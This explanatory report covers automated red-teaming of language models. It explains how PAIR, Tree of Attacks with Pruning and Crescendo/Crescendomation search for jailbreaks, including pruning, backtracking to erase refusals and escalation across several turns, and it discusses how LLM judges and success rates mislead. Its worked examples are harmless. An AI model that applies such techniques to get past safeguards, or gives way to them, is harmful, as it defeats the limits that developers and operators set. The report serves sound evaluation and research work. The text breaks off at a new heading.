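# Adaptive and multi-turn automated red-teaming: Tree of Attacks, Crescendo, PyRIT and the model-based judges they rely on

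## Fixed prompt lists and attacks that adapt

Automated red-teaming uses software to search for inputs that make a language model break its developer's rules. In Tree of Attacks with Pruning, from late 2023, and Crescendo, from April 2024, one language model does the searching and another judges whether it has succeeded. Microsoft's toolkit PyRIT lets testers run both methods on their own systems. An older, simpler test uses a fixed list of forbidden requests instead of a search. The tester sends each request to the model and counts how many it answers.

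A large language model learns from text collected across the web, including abuse, fraud and instructions for crimes. Developers therefore add a further stage of training called alignment. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes the prevailing method. Human annotators state which answers they prefer, a reward model learns to predict those preferences, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model towards answers the reward model scores highly. The resulting chatbot declines direct requests for something harmful, but this is a learned tendency, and rewording the request can get round it.

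*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) defines a jailbreak as a prompt designed to get past a system's safeguards and obtain what it would ordinarily refuse. The word also covers whole conversations that do the same. *Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) gives a mild example, in which a prompt asks how to cut down a stop sign. The jailbreak succeeds if the model explains how. It fails if the model declines, and also if the model doesn't refuse but explains how to make a stop sign instead.

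In the rest of this report, the target is the model or system under test, and the objective is the forbidden behaviour the tester wants to elicit from it. The attacker model, if there is one, is the language model that writes the messages. The judge is the model or rule used to decide whether a reply meets the objective.

### AdvBench and the search for refusal phrases

AdvBench, which Zou and colleagues released in July 2023, contains 500 harmful strings and 500 harmful behaviours phrased as instructions. An attack succeeds on a string if the target outputs it word for word, and on a behaviour if the target makes a reasonable attempt to comply. Zou and colleagues wrote 50 behaviours by hand, then prompted an uncensored open model to produce more, showing it five of their examples at a time and asking for ten new ones.

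This method fills a list quickly but probably also produces near-copies. Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, noted many duplicates in AdvBench, so they used a representative subset of 50 behaviours. Mehrotra and colleagues tested Tree of Attacks on that subset, and *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (August 2026) still drew on it. With only 50 objectives, each one moves the result by two percentage points.

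When Zou and colleagues sent 388 of the behaviours to commercial models unaltered, the success rate was 1.8% on GPT-3.5, 8.0% on GPT-4 and zero on Claude 1, Claude 2 and PaLM-2. They then appended strings of characters that an optimisation procedure had found on smaller open models, and counted a behaviour as a success if any of several such suffixes worked. The rate for the same behaviours rose to 86.6% on GPT-3.5 and 46.9% on GPT-4. For the behaviours that still failed on GPT-3.5, one of the researchers reworded the instruction by hand, spending at most 30 seconds on each, and got the model to comply with nearly all of them. The low scores on the unaltered list were therefore weak evidence that the models would refuse the same requests in another form.

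The replies also have to be judged, and when there are hundreds of them, a simple rule can save people from reading each one. Chao and colleagues attribute one such rule to Zou and colleagues. It searches each reply for phrases typical of refusals, such as apologies and statements of inability, and counts the reply as a jailbreak if it finds none. (The caption to the phrase list in Chao and colleagues' appendix mistakenly reverses this.) The method needs almost no computation and always gives the same reply the same verdict, which isn't guaranteed when a language model is the judge.

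The verdict is often wrong. The list includes "illegal" and "legally", as well as "creativity" and "awesome coffee", so a reply that fully complies and then adds a legal warning counts as a refusal. A reply that wanders off the subject without apologising, such as one giving instructions for making a stop sign, counts as a jailbreak. On 100 prompt–reply pairs, Chao and colleagues found that phrase matching agreed with the majority of three human annotators 80% of the time. *JailbreakBench* (2024) found 56.0% agreement on 300 examples, and *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness* found 62.0% on 100, where the rule counted more than half of the failed attempts as successes. The spread suggests that the rule's accuracy depends heavily on the kind of replies it is given. On those last 100 examples, GPT-4 agreed with the annotators 92.0% of the time, which largely explains why testers moved to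 models as judges.

### What a success rate counts

Testers usually report the attack success rate (ASR), which is the number of successes divided by the number of tries. The rate is ambiguous because a "try" can mean an objective or a single attempt at one. If a tester makes ten attempts at each of 50 objectives and succeeds exactly once on each, the ASR is 10% when counted by attempt and 100% when counted by objective. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that published rates mostly count objectives, despite the name, and that papers often leave the calculation unclear.

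The other difficulty is the judge. An attempt either meets the objective or does not, and the judge either passes it or does not, so there are four possible outcomes. In an invented example, 20 of 100 attempts really succeed.

| | Judge counts a success | Judge counts a failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real success | 16 (true positives) | 4 (false negatives) | 20 |
| Real failure | 8 (false positives) | 72 (true negatives) | 80 |
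| Total | 24 | 76 | 100 |

The judge is right 88 times out of 100. The measured ASR is 24%, and the true ASR is 20%. Precision is the share of judged successes that are real, 16 out of 24, or 67%. Recall is the share of real successes that the judge finds, 16 out of 20, or 80%. A judge can therefore have respectable accuracy and still be wrong about a third of the jailbreaks it reports. These numbers are invented, but *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) reports a similar gap for a judge with 85.5% accuracy and 64.7% precision.

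Chouldechova and colleagues give the general relation. Write α for the true success rate, TPR for the share of real successes that the judge passes (the recall) and FPR for the share of real failures that it passes. On average, then,

measured ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

In the example this is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.24. If the same judge scores a much safer target, one that actually yields in only 2% of attempts, the measured rate is 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98, or about 11%, and precision falls to about 14%. The judge's error rates are the same, but it has more failures to misread, so most of the "jailbreaks" in the log are mistakes. A tester who looks only at the judge's accuracy on an earlier, more balanced sample will not anticipate this.

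### Static and adaptive tests

In a static prompt set, the tester chooses every prompt before the target answers anything. Each prompt is p = f(o), where o is the objective and f may be a person, a template or an optimisation run on another model. Because f does not depend on the target's replies, the same prompts can be sent to any target.

In an adaptive attack the next message depends on what has happened so far:

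mₜ = A(o, hₜ₋₁), with hₜ₋₁ = (m₁, r₁, s₁, …, mₜ₋₁, rₜ₋₁, sₜ₋₁).

Here A is the attacker model, m a message, r the target's reply and s the judge's score. PAIR, introduced by Chao and colleagues, adds little to this formula. The attacker model writes a prompt, the target replies and the judge scores the pair. If the attempt fails, the prompt, reply and score are added to the attacker's history, and it writes another prompt. The loop ends when the judge reports a success or the query limit is reached.

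As a harmless example, a tester might want a pancake recipe from a library's chatbot that has been instructed to talk only about books. With a fixed prompt list, every library's chatbot gets the same request for the recipe. An attacker model that reads the reply "I can only discuss books" may ask about a cookbook next. If the chatbot had given a different reason for declining, the attacker's second message would have been different.

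Whether a prompt set is static or adaptive doesn't depend on the number of attempts or on how much computation went into the prompts beforehand. A tester who sends the same sentence fifty times and keeps the worst answer is still using a static set. Zou and colleagues found their suffixes through a long search on open models, but the suffixes were fixed strings by the time they were sent to GPT-4. Chouldechova and colleagues call this a transfer attack. In a direct attack, the tester searches on the target itself.

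A static set is useful for comparing models because every target gets the same prompts. If one model answers 5% of them and another 20%, the difference does not come from the prompts, though it may still come from the judge. Maple and colleagues rely on this in the current MLCommons benchmark, which applies known jailbreak techniques to 264 shared requests on eight open-weight systems. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% for the plain requests to 18.65% under attack.

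A fixed test becomes less useful once developers know its prompts. Zou and colleagues showed their results to the companies before publication and expected the printed examples to stop working soon. They also proposed training models on the attacks paired with correct refusals. Doing this with a known list will improve a model's score on that list, but may not improve much else. Maple and colleagues warn that a system may learn to recognise the form of a jailbreak and reject the prompt even when the underlying request is harmless. Three of the five larger systems in their test gave unsafe answers less often under attack than to the plain requests. Such training would produce that pattern, but they also mention genuine robustness, errors by the judge and failure to understand the altered prompt as possible explanations. They keep their attack set secret, partly to stop developers from fitting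 their systems to it, so outside groups cannot freely rerun the test and need permission to inspect its details.

An adaptive attack does not lose its effectiveness in the same way, because the attacker model writes new prompts for each target. A transfer experiment by Mehrotra and colleagues shows how closely those prompts depend on the target. Tree of Attacks had found working prompts for 42 of the 50 AdvBench objectives on GPT-4-Turbo. When these 42 prompts were sent to other models, 34 worked on GPT-4o, six on Claude 3 Opus and none on Llama-2-7B. But Tree of Attacks succeeded on 60% of the 50 objectives when it searched for prompts on Claude 3 Opus directly. Testing with only the 42 saved prompts would therefore have made Claude 3 Opus look much harder to jailbreak than it was.

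Adaptive attacks make results harder to compare. Each target receives different prompts, and generally a different number of them, so a difference in ASR reflects both how well the targets resist and how well the attacker model happened to search. If the attacker model samples its words at random, as in PAIR, even the same target gets a different test on each run. The judge also matters more, because a wrong verdict in a static test affects only one entry in the count, while in an adaptive attack the score is part of the history, and a wrong one can end the search early or send it in a useless direction.

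### Adaptive does not mean multi-turn

An attack is called adaptive because of what the attacker model reads before it writes, and multi-turn because of what the target reads before it answers. The target sees one isolated prompt in a single-turn test and a conversation that includes its own earlier replies in a multi-turn test. People often confuse the two properties because a chat with a persistent human has both, but some attacks have only one and some have neither.

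| | Target sees one isolated prompt | Target sees a conversation |
|---|---|---|
| **Static** | AdvBench; the MLCommons benchmark | Stored dialogues, such as MHJ and MultiBreak |
| **Adaptive** | PAIR; Tree of Attacks | Crescendo |

PAIR and Tree of Attacks belong in the lower left cell. Their attacker model keeps the full record of failed prompts, but each attempt starts a new conversation with the target, which answers "without context or history" (Chao and colleagues). Crescendo also adapts, but within one conversation, starting with innocent questions and building on the target's answers. Usage of "multi-turn" varies. In *Building Safe GenAI Applications*, a survey of red-teaming, Purpura, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) list PAIR and Tree of Attacks as an "iterative" variety of multi-turn attack, though they concede that such attacks do not rely on a rich history of conversation with the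 target. When a paper reports a "multi-turn" success rate, it is therefore worth checking whether the target saw more than one turn.

The upper right cell is the least familiar. *MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares several collections of stored conversations. One of them, MHJ, contains 537 dialogues by human testers, with between two and 34 turns. *MultiBreak*'s own collection has 10,389 entries of two to six turns. It was built adaptively, by repeatedly training attacker models on the prompts that had worked against a panel of models. But the finished collection is static, because the user's messages are now fixed and a new target gets the third message whatever it said in reply to the second. If the third message refers to a detail that the original model supplied and the new one did not, the conversation stops making sense, and a refusal or a puzzled answer at that point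 is weak evidence of safety.

If Crescendo has a higher success rate than AdvBench, either adaptation or multi-turn conversation could be the cause, because Crescendo uses both and AdvBench uses neither. To measure the effect of conversation, one has to hold adaptation fixed by comparing methods within the table's bottom row.

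## Late 2023: Tree of Attacks with Pruning

Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) extends PAIR. Mehrotra and colleagues kept PAIR's attacker model, attacker instructions and judge, but changed how the search allocates its queries. Differences between the two methods' results should therefore come mostly from the search.

### PAIR revises one prompt at a time

PAIR, short for Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement, treats the target as a black box. The tester can send prompts and read replies but can't inspect the model's weights. The suffix search by Zou and colleagues needs a model's weights. In the comparison Chao and colleagues published in October 2023, the suffix search used about 256,000 queries per objective, while PAIR often needed fewer than twenty.

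In each round the attacker model writes a new prompt and a short assessment of why the last one failed and what to change. Only the prompt goes to the target. The judge, GPT-4 in the original experiments, reads the prompt and the reply and gives a score from 1 to 10. A refusal or an irrelevant answer gets 1, and a full, detailed answer to the objective gets 10, the only score that counts as a jailbreak. The lower scores guide the attacker model, which can build on a prompt that scored 6 and drop an approach that keeps scoring 1.

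Long chains of revisions were a poor use of queries. Chao and colleagues tested two open models, Mixtral as attacker and Vicuna as target, and found that jailbreaks were most likely on the first or second prompt. The success rate fell in runs of more than 50 rounds because the attacker model got stuck in a loop. PAIR therefore runs many short chains, called streams, in parallel. Each stream lasts three rounds and has no access to the others. The first version of PAIR used 20 streams, or at most 60 queries per objective, and a later version uses 30 streams.

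The finding about early prompts complicates the description of PAIR as an adaptive attack. PAIR writes each stream's first prompt before the target has replied, so when that prompt works, PAIR has succeeded by making many separate attempts. Vicuna is an easy target, though, and revision may matter more on models that refuse more often.

The success rate also depends on the attacker model. On the 100 objectives of JailbreakBench, PAIR succeeded on 88% with Mixtral as attacker, 78% with the smaller Vicuna and 69% with GPT-3.5. The target was Vicuna in all three runs, so the 19-point spread comes entirely from the test. Chao and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 did worst because of its own safety training and because a closed model is harder to hold to the required output format. When they left out the written assessment, the rate fell from 93% to 87%. The 93% and the earlier 88% appear to come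 from the same configuration, so this drop is weak evidence that the assessment helps.

### From a chain to a tree

TAP starts from a root that holds the objective and an empty history. It then repeats four steps.

1. For each prompt still in play, the attacker model writes b variants. It reads the earlier prompts, replies and scores on that prompt's own branch, and nothing from other branches.
2. The judge compares each variant with the objective and answers yes or no to one question: does this prompt still ask for the same information? TAP deletes the variants that don't, before the target sees them.
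3. TAP sends each remaining variant to the target in a new conversation, and the judge scores the reply from 1 to 10. A score of 10 ends the search, and TAP returns the prompt that earned it.
4. If no reply scored 10 and more than w variants remain, TAP keeps the w with the highest scores, breaking ties arbitrarily, and deletes the rest.

The search gives up after d rounds. The three settings are the branching factor b, the width w and the depth d.

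Step 2 includes a topic check because attacker models drift off topic. In the earlier stop-sign example, an attempt to soften the wording may produce a prompt about how to repair the sign, and the answer would be useless to the tester. The judge needs only the prompt for this check, so a variant can be deleted without querying the target.

*Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (2026), which builds on TAP, restates the procedure as a beam search, a standard method that extends several partial solutions at once and keeps a fixed number of the best after each step. In slightly simplified notation, let Sₜ be the prompts kept after round t, and let Cₜ₊₁ be all the variants that the attacker model writes from them. Then

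Vₜ₊₁ = {p in Cₜ₊₁ : p is on topic}

Sₜ₊₁ = the w members of Vₜ₊₁ with the highest r(p),

where r(p) is the judge's score for the target's reply to p. Microsoft's *Tree of Attacks with Pruning (Multi-Turn)*, a page of the PyRIT documentation, calls the method breadth-first search with pruning, which amounts to the same thing.

The formula shows that TAP ranks only the newest prompts. If a prompt scores 7 and its variants score 2, the variants still replace it, so the search can get worse from one round to the next. But the attacker model can return to the earlier approach, because the prompt and its score remain in the history it reads.

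PAIR is the special case of TAP with a branching factor of 1 (b = 1) and no pruning. Each prompt has only one child, so the tree is a single chain and step 4 has nothing to delete. Switching off the topic check as well leaves PAIR's loop of writing, querying and scoring. The open-source tool garak, which scans language models for vulnerabilities, implements PAIR by running its TAP code with PAIR's settings.

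PAIR, run as its designers recommend, consists of independent streams of three rounds each. A stream whose first prompt scores 1 gets two more rounds, the same as a stream whose first prompt scores 8. TAP can drop the weaker branch and use its queries on variants of the stronger one.

### A small tree worked by hand

Suppose an operator tells a chatbot never to use the word "blue", and a tester wants to know whether the rule holds. The objective is to get a reply that contains the word. The judge gives a score of 10 if the word appears and a lower score otherwise, based on how close the reply comes. The settings are b = 2, w = 2 and d = 3. In this invented run, each letter stands for one prompt.

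| Round | Prompt | Variant of | On topic? | Target's reply | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A: asks the colour of a clear sky | root | yes | "Azure" | 5 | kept |
| 1 | B: asks which word is banned | root | yes | declines | 1 | kept |
| 2 | C: asks which colour lies between green and indigo in a rainbow | A | yes | "Four letters, starting with b" | 8 | kept |
| 2 | D: asks what the Spanish word "azul" means | A | yes | "The colour of the sea" | 4 | kept |
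| 2 | E: asks for a hint about the banned word | B | yes | declines | 1 | deleted |
| 2 | F: asks how to paint a fence | B | no | none | none | deleted unsent |
| 3 | G: asks for the colour of a cornflower | C | yes | "Cobalt" | 5 | search goes on |
| 3 | H: asks for the full title of Gershwin's 1924 rhapsody | C | yes | "Rhapsody in Blue" | 10 | search ends |
| 3 | I: asks for the Spanish word for "green" | D | no | none | none | deleted unsent |
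| 3 | J: asks which colour mixes with yellow to make green | D | yes | none | none | never sent |

B gets the lowest possible score in the first round but survives because the tree has room for two prompts. In the second round, three prompts have scores and only two can stay, so TAP deletes E, which ends the line that began with B. When the target answers H, it has no record of the four earlier times it avoided the word.

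In this run, the attacker model writes ten prompts, the target answers seven queries, and the judge makes 17 evaluations (ten topic checks and seven scores). Published query counts for TAP include only the messages to the target, so they leave out most of the computation.

### How many queries a search can use

At the start of a round there are at most w prompts to extend. In the early rounds there are fewer, because the tree has not had time to grow that wide. Round i + 1 starts with at most min(bⁱ, w) prompts and produces b variants of each, so a search of d rounds sends at most

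Σ b × min(bⁱ, w), with i running from 0 to d − 1.

For the small tree, this is 2 + 4 + 4 = 10 queries. A looser bound, w × b × d, gives 12 because it counts the tree as full from the start.

Mehrotra and colleagues set the branching factor b to 4 and both the width w and the depth d to 10. The algorithm then sends at most 4 queries in the first round, 16 in the second and 40 in each of the remaining eight, for a total of 340, compared with the looser bound of 400. The sum in their appendix comes to 380 because it runs to i = d, one round more than their description of the algorithm allows. garak uses the same three values as defaults, while PyRIT defaults to a branching factor of 2, a width of 3 and a depth of 5.

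Actual searches used far fewer queries. On Llama-2-7B, TAP failed on 48 of 50 objectives, and a failed search should continue through all ten rounds. If those 48 searches had each used 340 queries, the average over the 50 objectives would have been at least 326. Mehrotra and colleagues report an average of 66.4, so pruning must have removed about four fifths of the possible queries, either directly or by ending a branch before it could produce more.

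### The test on 50 AdvBench requests

Mehrotra and colleagues ran both methods on the 50-objective subset of AdvBench. Vicuna-13B wrote the prompts and GPT-4 judged the replies. Where possible, the targets ran at temperature zero, which makes a model always choose the most likely next word. The success rates below are shares of objectives, and the query counts are averages over all objectives, including those where the search failed. The targets date from 2023 and the first half of 2024, so the table shows how the two methods compared at the time and is of little use for judging current models.

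| Target | TAP: success | TAP: mean queries | PAIR: success | PAIR: mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 98% | 11.8 | 94% | 14.7 |
| Llama-2-7B | 4% | 66.4 | 0% | 60.0 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 76% | 23.1 | 56% | 37.7 |
| GPT-4 | 90% | 28.8 | 60% | 39.6 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 84% | 22.5 | 44% | 47.1 |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 16.2 | 78% | 40.3 |
| PaLM-2 | 98% | 16.2 | 86% | 27.6 |
| Gemini Pro | 96% | 12.4 | 81% | 11.3 |
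| Claude 3 Opus | 60% | 116.2 | 24% | 55.0 |

TAP had a higher success rate than PAIR on every target. On GPT-4, TAP succeeded on 45 of 50 objectives and PAIR on 30, a difference too large to be plausibly due to chance. On Llama-2-7B, TAP succeeded on two and PAIR on none, which could easily be chance. PAIR's reported 81% on Gemini Pro can't be exactly right, because no whole number of successes out of 50 gives that rate. When the researchers labelled the replies themselves, without knowing which method had produced them, TAP's lead on GPT-4 narrowed to 74% against 60%.

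TAP averages 28.8 queries on GPT-4 and PAIR averages 39.6, but much of that difference comes from TAP failing less often, because failed attempts use the most queries. PAIR stops at 60 queries, as its average of exactly 60.0 on Llama-2-7B confirms. If its 20 failures on GPT-4 used 60 each, they account for 24 of the 39.6 queries in its average, and its 30 successes took about 26 each. The paper's introduction gives PAIR's average on GPT-4 as 37.7 queries, but that is the figure for GPT-3.5.

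On Claude 3 Opus, TAP's success rate was 36 points higher than PAIR's, but TAP also used more than twice as many queries. PAIR had nearly exhausted its limit of 60 queries, while TAP's limit was 340, so a longer run of PAIR might have closed some of the gap.

Mehrotra and colleagues repeated the comparison on 123 new objectives, which they generated after designing TAP and running the first tests. This guards against settings that happen to suit the original 50. The results were close to the first ones, with 89% for TAP and 60% for PAIR on GPT-4, and 85% and 52% on GPT-4-Turbo. However, an uncensored language model produced the new objectives by rewording the old ones, so they test the same kinds of request.

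In another experiment, the researchers filtered each target's replies with Llama Guard, a small model trained to classify exchanges as safe or unsafe, and replaced the unsafe replies with a refusal. TAP still achieved 84% of objectives on GPT-4 and 80% on GPT-4-Turbo, compared with 39% and 22% for PAIR. On GPT-4o, the filter raised TAP's average number of queries from 16.2 to 50.0.

With the filter in place, some success rates rose. TAP's rate on GPT-3.5 went from 76% to 84%, and PAIR's rate on Claude 3 Opus doubled from 24% to 48%, ahead of TAP's 44%. A filter that can only turn answers into refusals shouldn't make a target easier to jailbreak, so the increases probably come from chance in the attacker model's sampling, the judge, or changes to the hosted models between runs. Whatever the cause, PAIR's 24-point swing makes TAP's original 60% to 24% lead over PAIR on Claude 3 Opus look much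 less reliable than the result on GPT-4, which was reproduced with the new objectives. PAIR's rates had also differed between the two research groups, though only slightly on GPT-4, where Chao and colleagues had reported 62%.

### What branching and pruning contribute

To test branching and the topic check separately, Mehrotra and colleagues ran two reduced versions of the method on GPT-4-Turbo. One had a branching factor of 1, and the other kept the branching but left out the topic check. They call the second version "No-Prune", but it still cut the tree back to the ten best prompts after each round. The main test's result for PAIR, which uses neither, completes a two-by-two comparison.

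| | Without topic check | With topic check |
|---|---|---|
| **One variant per prompt** | 44%, 47.1 queries (PAIR) | 48%, 33.1 queries |
| **Four variants per prompt** | 72%, 55.4 queries | 84%, 22.5 queries (TAP) |

Branching raised the success rate more than the topic check did. It added 28 percentage points without the topic check and 36 with it. The topic check added 4 points to single chains and 12 to the branching search, where it also cut the number of queries by more than half.

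Mehrotra and colleagues attribute the benefit of branching to variety. PAIR's streams all start from the same history, and many of their first prompts follow nearly identical strategies. In a tree, the attacker model writes only four prompts from any one history, and after the first round the branches give it different replies and scores to respond to. A later version of PAIR addresses the same problem by dividing its streams among three persuasive approaches. On Vicuna, role-playing accounted for 82 of the 88 jailbreaks.

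The single-chain version probably understates what a single chain can do. Since one chain sends few queries, Mehrotra and colleagues repeated it 40 times per objective and counted a success if any repetition worked. Even so, it averaged only 33.1 queries per objective. The 26 objectives on which it failed cannot have used more than about 64 queries each, or 1.6 per repetition, although every repetition could have lasted ten rounds. The topic check is the likely reason, because deleting an off-topic prompt ends a chain, while a tree can continue with its other variants. Removing the branches therefore also removed most of the chances to revise a prompt, so the 36-point drop can't be attributed to branching alone. The comparison without the topic check avoids this problem, though PAIR has a lower query limit than the branching version there.

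The topic check saves queries because TAP doesn't send the prompts it deletes. It should also raise the success rate, for two reasons. Mehrotra and colleagues found that most of the prompts their attacker model wrote for PAIR were off topic, and that one off-topic prompt in the history made the next more likely to be off topic too. Deleting such prompts keeps them out of the history. It also keeps them from displacing better prompts. A harmless answer to an off-topic question and a refusal of an on-topic one both deserve a score of 1, so without the check, TAP might keep the off-topic prompt and delete the on-topic one when it has more low-scoring prompts than it can keep.

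The reported query averages don't entirely fit this account. Without the topic check, a failed search should use all 340 queries, so 14 failures out of 50 would by themselves bring the average to about 95, but the published average is 55.4. Either something else ended branches early, perhaps attacker outputs in the wrong format, or the average leaves something out. The topic check plausibly saves queries, but exactly how many is uncertain.

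The remaining part, selecting the ten best prompts by score, is half of the method's pruning, and both reduced versions keep it. Two results suggest that it mattered little here. A tree with four variants per prompt has at most 4 prompts after one round and 16 after two, so selection can't begin before the end of the second round, when the search has used at most 20 queries. TAP averaged 22.5 queries on GPT-4-Turbo, including the long failures, so many of the successful searches must have finished before there was anything to select. Mehrotra and colleagues also tested a judge that gave only pass or fail, which left all failed prompts tied and made the selection arbitrary. TAP's success rate was then 86%, no worse than with the ten-point scale. Selection by score could still be useful on a harder target, where searches last longer.

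### Transfer and cost

Like TAP's prompts, the prompts that PAIR found on GPT-4-Turbo mostly worked on GPT-4o and mostly failed on Claude 3 Opus. Of PAIR's 22 prompts, 18 (82%) worked on GPT-4o and seven (32%) worked on Claude 3 Opus. TAP's prompts worked about as often on GPT-4o (81%) but less often on Claude 3 Opus (14%).

PAIR's higher transfer rate on Claude 3 Opus may reflect easier objectives rather than more portable prompts. PAIR had succeeded on only 22 of the 50 objectives, and Mehrotra and colleagues suggest that these were easy to achieve on any model. TAP had succeeded on 42, including harder ones that bring its transfer rate down. A fair comparison would include only objectives on which both methods had succeeded.

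Transfer also depends on which model the search targeted. Of 45 prompts that TAP found on GPT-4, 29 worked on Vicuna, but only seven of the 49 it found on Vicuna worked on GPT-4. This may be because TAP stops at the first prompt that works, and on an easy target that prompt need not be very good. A tester who searches on an open model to save money will therefore tend to collect prompts that a stronger model refuses.

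These transfer counts are all somewhat generous. GPT-4's verdicts varied from one call to the next, so Mehrotra and colleagues asked it ten times about each transferred prompt and counted a success if any of the ten verdicts was positive. This rule catches successes that a single call would miss, but it also gives the judge ten chances to return a false positive.

With GPT-4 as judge, TAP cost less than $3 per objective on every commercial target for which Mehrotra and colleagues report a cost, or less than $150 for a full run over 50 objectives. It needs no specialised hardware if all three models are available over the internet, and the queries within a round can run in parallel. Chao and colleagues report about three cents and 34 seconds per success for PAIR, but they used a different attacker model and Vicuna as the target.

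### Later trees

In TAP, each node is a prompt, and TAP discards the tree when the search for one objective ends. *TreeTeaming* (2026), which tests models that accept images as well as text, instead builds a tree of strategies, with general categories of attack as branches and particular strategies as leaves. It begins with one to three categories and three to six strategies. When it needs a new strategy, a language model reads the whole tree and proposes one meant to differ from those already there. This addresses the repetition that Mehrotra and colleagues observed in PAIR more directly than branching does, because TAP's attacker model never sees the other branches.

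*RedTWIZ* (2025) also keeps a tree of strategies, and removes a branch when its cumulative success rate falls below a threshold. A success rate over many attempts is a more reliable basis for pruning than TAP's single score, which one misjudged reply can distort. But it takes many more attempts to collect, and is useful only if strategies carry over between objectives and targets. *RedTWIZ* offers some evidence that they do, since strategies gathered in conversations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet were more successful on Llama models than on Claude itself.

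*Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (2025) uses a tree to train the attacker model, which receives a reward when a conversation ends in a jailbreak. At each turn the attacker model tries several next messages, and the system discards branches that have drifted from the objective, much as TAP does with single prompts. Because each branch continues a conversation, the attack is multi-turn as well as adaptive.

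## April 2024: Crescendo

Crescendo keeps the whole attack in one conversation, unlike Tree of Attacks. *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024) describes a tester who opens with an innocuous question related to the objective and then asks for a little more at each turn. The three Microsoft researchers posted the first version in April 2024 and the latest in February 2025, and the USENIX Security conference accepted the paper for 2025.

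Each message should look harmless on its own. Where possible, it also refers to something the target has just written, so the tester never has to name the objective. Typically, the tester asks for general information on a subject, then for more detail on one part of the answer, then for that material as an article, and finally for a change of tone. The target would have refused a direct request for the finished article.

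Russinovich and colleagues give two reasons why this should work. Language models tend to continue patterns, and they give weight to recent text, especially text they generated themselves. Russinovich and Salem (2025), in *Crescendo*, an article for the USENIX magazine, compare the method with the "foot-in-the-door" technique in psychology, in which agreeing to a small request makes a person more likely to agree to a larger one. The comparison describes the behaviour well enough, but it doesn't show that the cause is the same.

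The method also leaves very little harmful content in the user's messages for an input filter to detect. A filter on the target's output can still catch the final answer.

Before automating Crescendo, its inventors tested it by hand on six models, including GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and Claude 3. They used ten tasks, ranging from misinformation to instructions for illegal activities, and allowed themselves at most four attempts at each. Their results table shows success in 59 of 60 combinations of model and task, though an output filter intervened in two of them, both on Gemini Pro. The one failure is Gemini Ultra on a drug-related task. The paper's introduction instead describes Claude 2 as fully resistant to one of the sexual tasks, which the table marks as a success. The inventors chose the questions and judged the answers themselves, so the test shows that Crescendo can work on these models,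 but not how often it would work for someone else.

### Crescendomation

In Crescendomation, the automated version of Crescendo, an attacker model writes the questions. Russinovich and colleagues used GPT-4 as the attacker and as all three judges described below. The attacker's instructions explain the method and include examples of successful conversations. A run lasts up to ten rounds, and each round has these steps:

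1. The attacker model reads the objective, its own record of the run and the target's latest reply. It writes the next question and a short summary of that reply.
2. The target receives the question along with the conversation so far, and answers.
3. The Refusal Judge decides whether the target declined or a content filter intervened. If so, Crescendomation deletes the question from the target's history and goes to the next round. This is backtracking.
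4. If the target did answer, the reply joins its history. The Judge then compares the reply with the objective and returns a verdict of success or failure, a percentage for how fully the reply accomplishes the task, and an explanation.
5. The Secondary Judge reads the explanation and reverses the verdict where the reasoning is inconsistent, since GPT-4 sometimes agreed that a reply fulfilled the task and still declined to call it a success.
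6. The verdict and percentage go into the attacker model's record, together with the summary.

To keep the record short, the attacker model reads the newest reply in full but only a running summary of the older ones.

The attacker model and the target therefore have separate histories. In the notation used earlier, let gₜ be the conversation that the target has in its history after round t. Then

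rₜ = T(gₜ₋₁, mₜ)

gₜ = gₜ₋₁ if the Refusal Judge finds a refusal

gₜ = (gₜ₋₁, mₜ, rₜ) otherwise,

where T is the target. The attacker model's record grows in every round, including the refused ones, so it differs from the target's history from the first refusal onwards.

Russinovich and colleagues ran each task ten times independently, starting each run with both histories empty. A run counts as a success if the judges accept at least one reply in it. With ten rounds per run, Crescendomation can send the target at most 100 messages per task.

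They also set a limit of ten backtracks per run. In the published algorithm, however, a refused question still uses up a round, so a ten-round run can't contain more than ten refusals, and the limit matters only in longer runs. The algorithm also has no instruction to stop after a success, although the text describes the cycle as ending there. This doesn't affect the success rate, since a run that has succeeded once stays a success, but it would change the number of queries.

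### A refusal and a backtrack, step by step

Suppose a museum has told its chatbot never to write verse, and a tester wants it to write a limerick about a teapot. In this invented run, Q1 to Q4 are the attacker model's questions.

| Round | Question | Target's reply | Verdict | Target's history after the round | Attacker's record after the round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Q1: asks what Edward Lear was known for | His drawings and his limericks | answered, 0% | Q1 and its reply | Q1 |
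| 2 | Q2: asks how those poems are built | Five lines, rhyming AABBA | answered, 20% | Q1, Q2 and both replies | Q1, Q2 |
| 3 | Q3: asks for a limerick about a teapot | "I can't write verse" | refused | Q1, Q2 and both replies | Q1, Q2, Q3 (refused) |
| 4 | Q4: asks to see that pattern at work, with a teapot as the subject | Five rhyming lines about a teapot | success, 100% | Q1, Q2, Q4 and their replies | Q1, Q2, Q3 (refused), Q4 |

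The target's history is the same after round 3 as after round 2, because Q3 was removed and the refusal was never added. Q4 is therefore the third question in that history, which is a friendly conversation about Edward Lear. The attacker model still has Q3 in its record, marked as refused, and can infer that asking outright for a limerick was a mistake. Q4 avoids the word "limerick" and refers to the target's own description of the form.

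Without the backtrack, Q4 would have come directly after the target's refusal of nearly the same request. In Tree of Attacks, the target has no record of its refusals or its helpful answers. Backtracking lets the tester delete the refusals and keep the rest of the conversation.

### Who can backtrack

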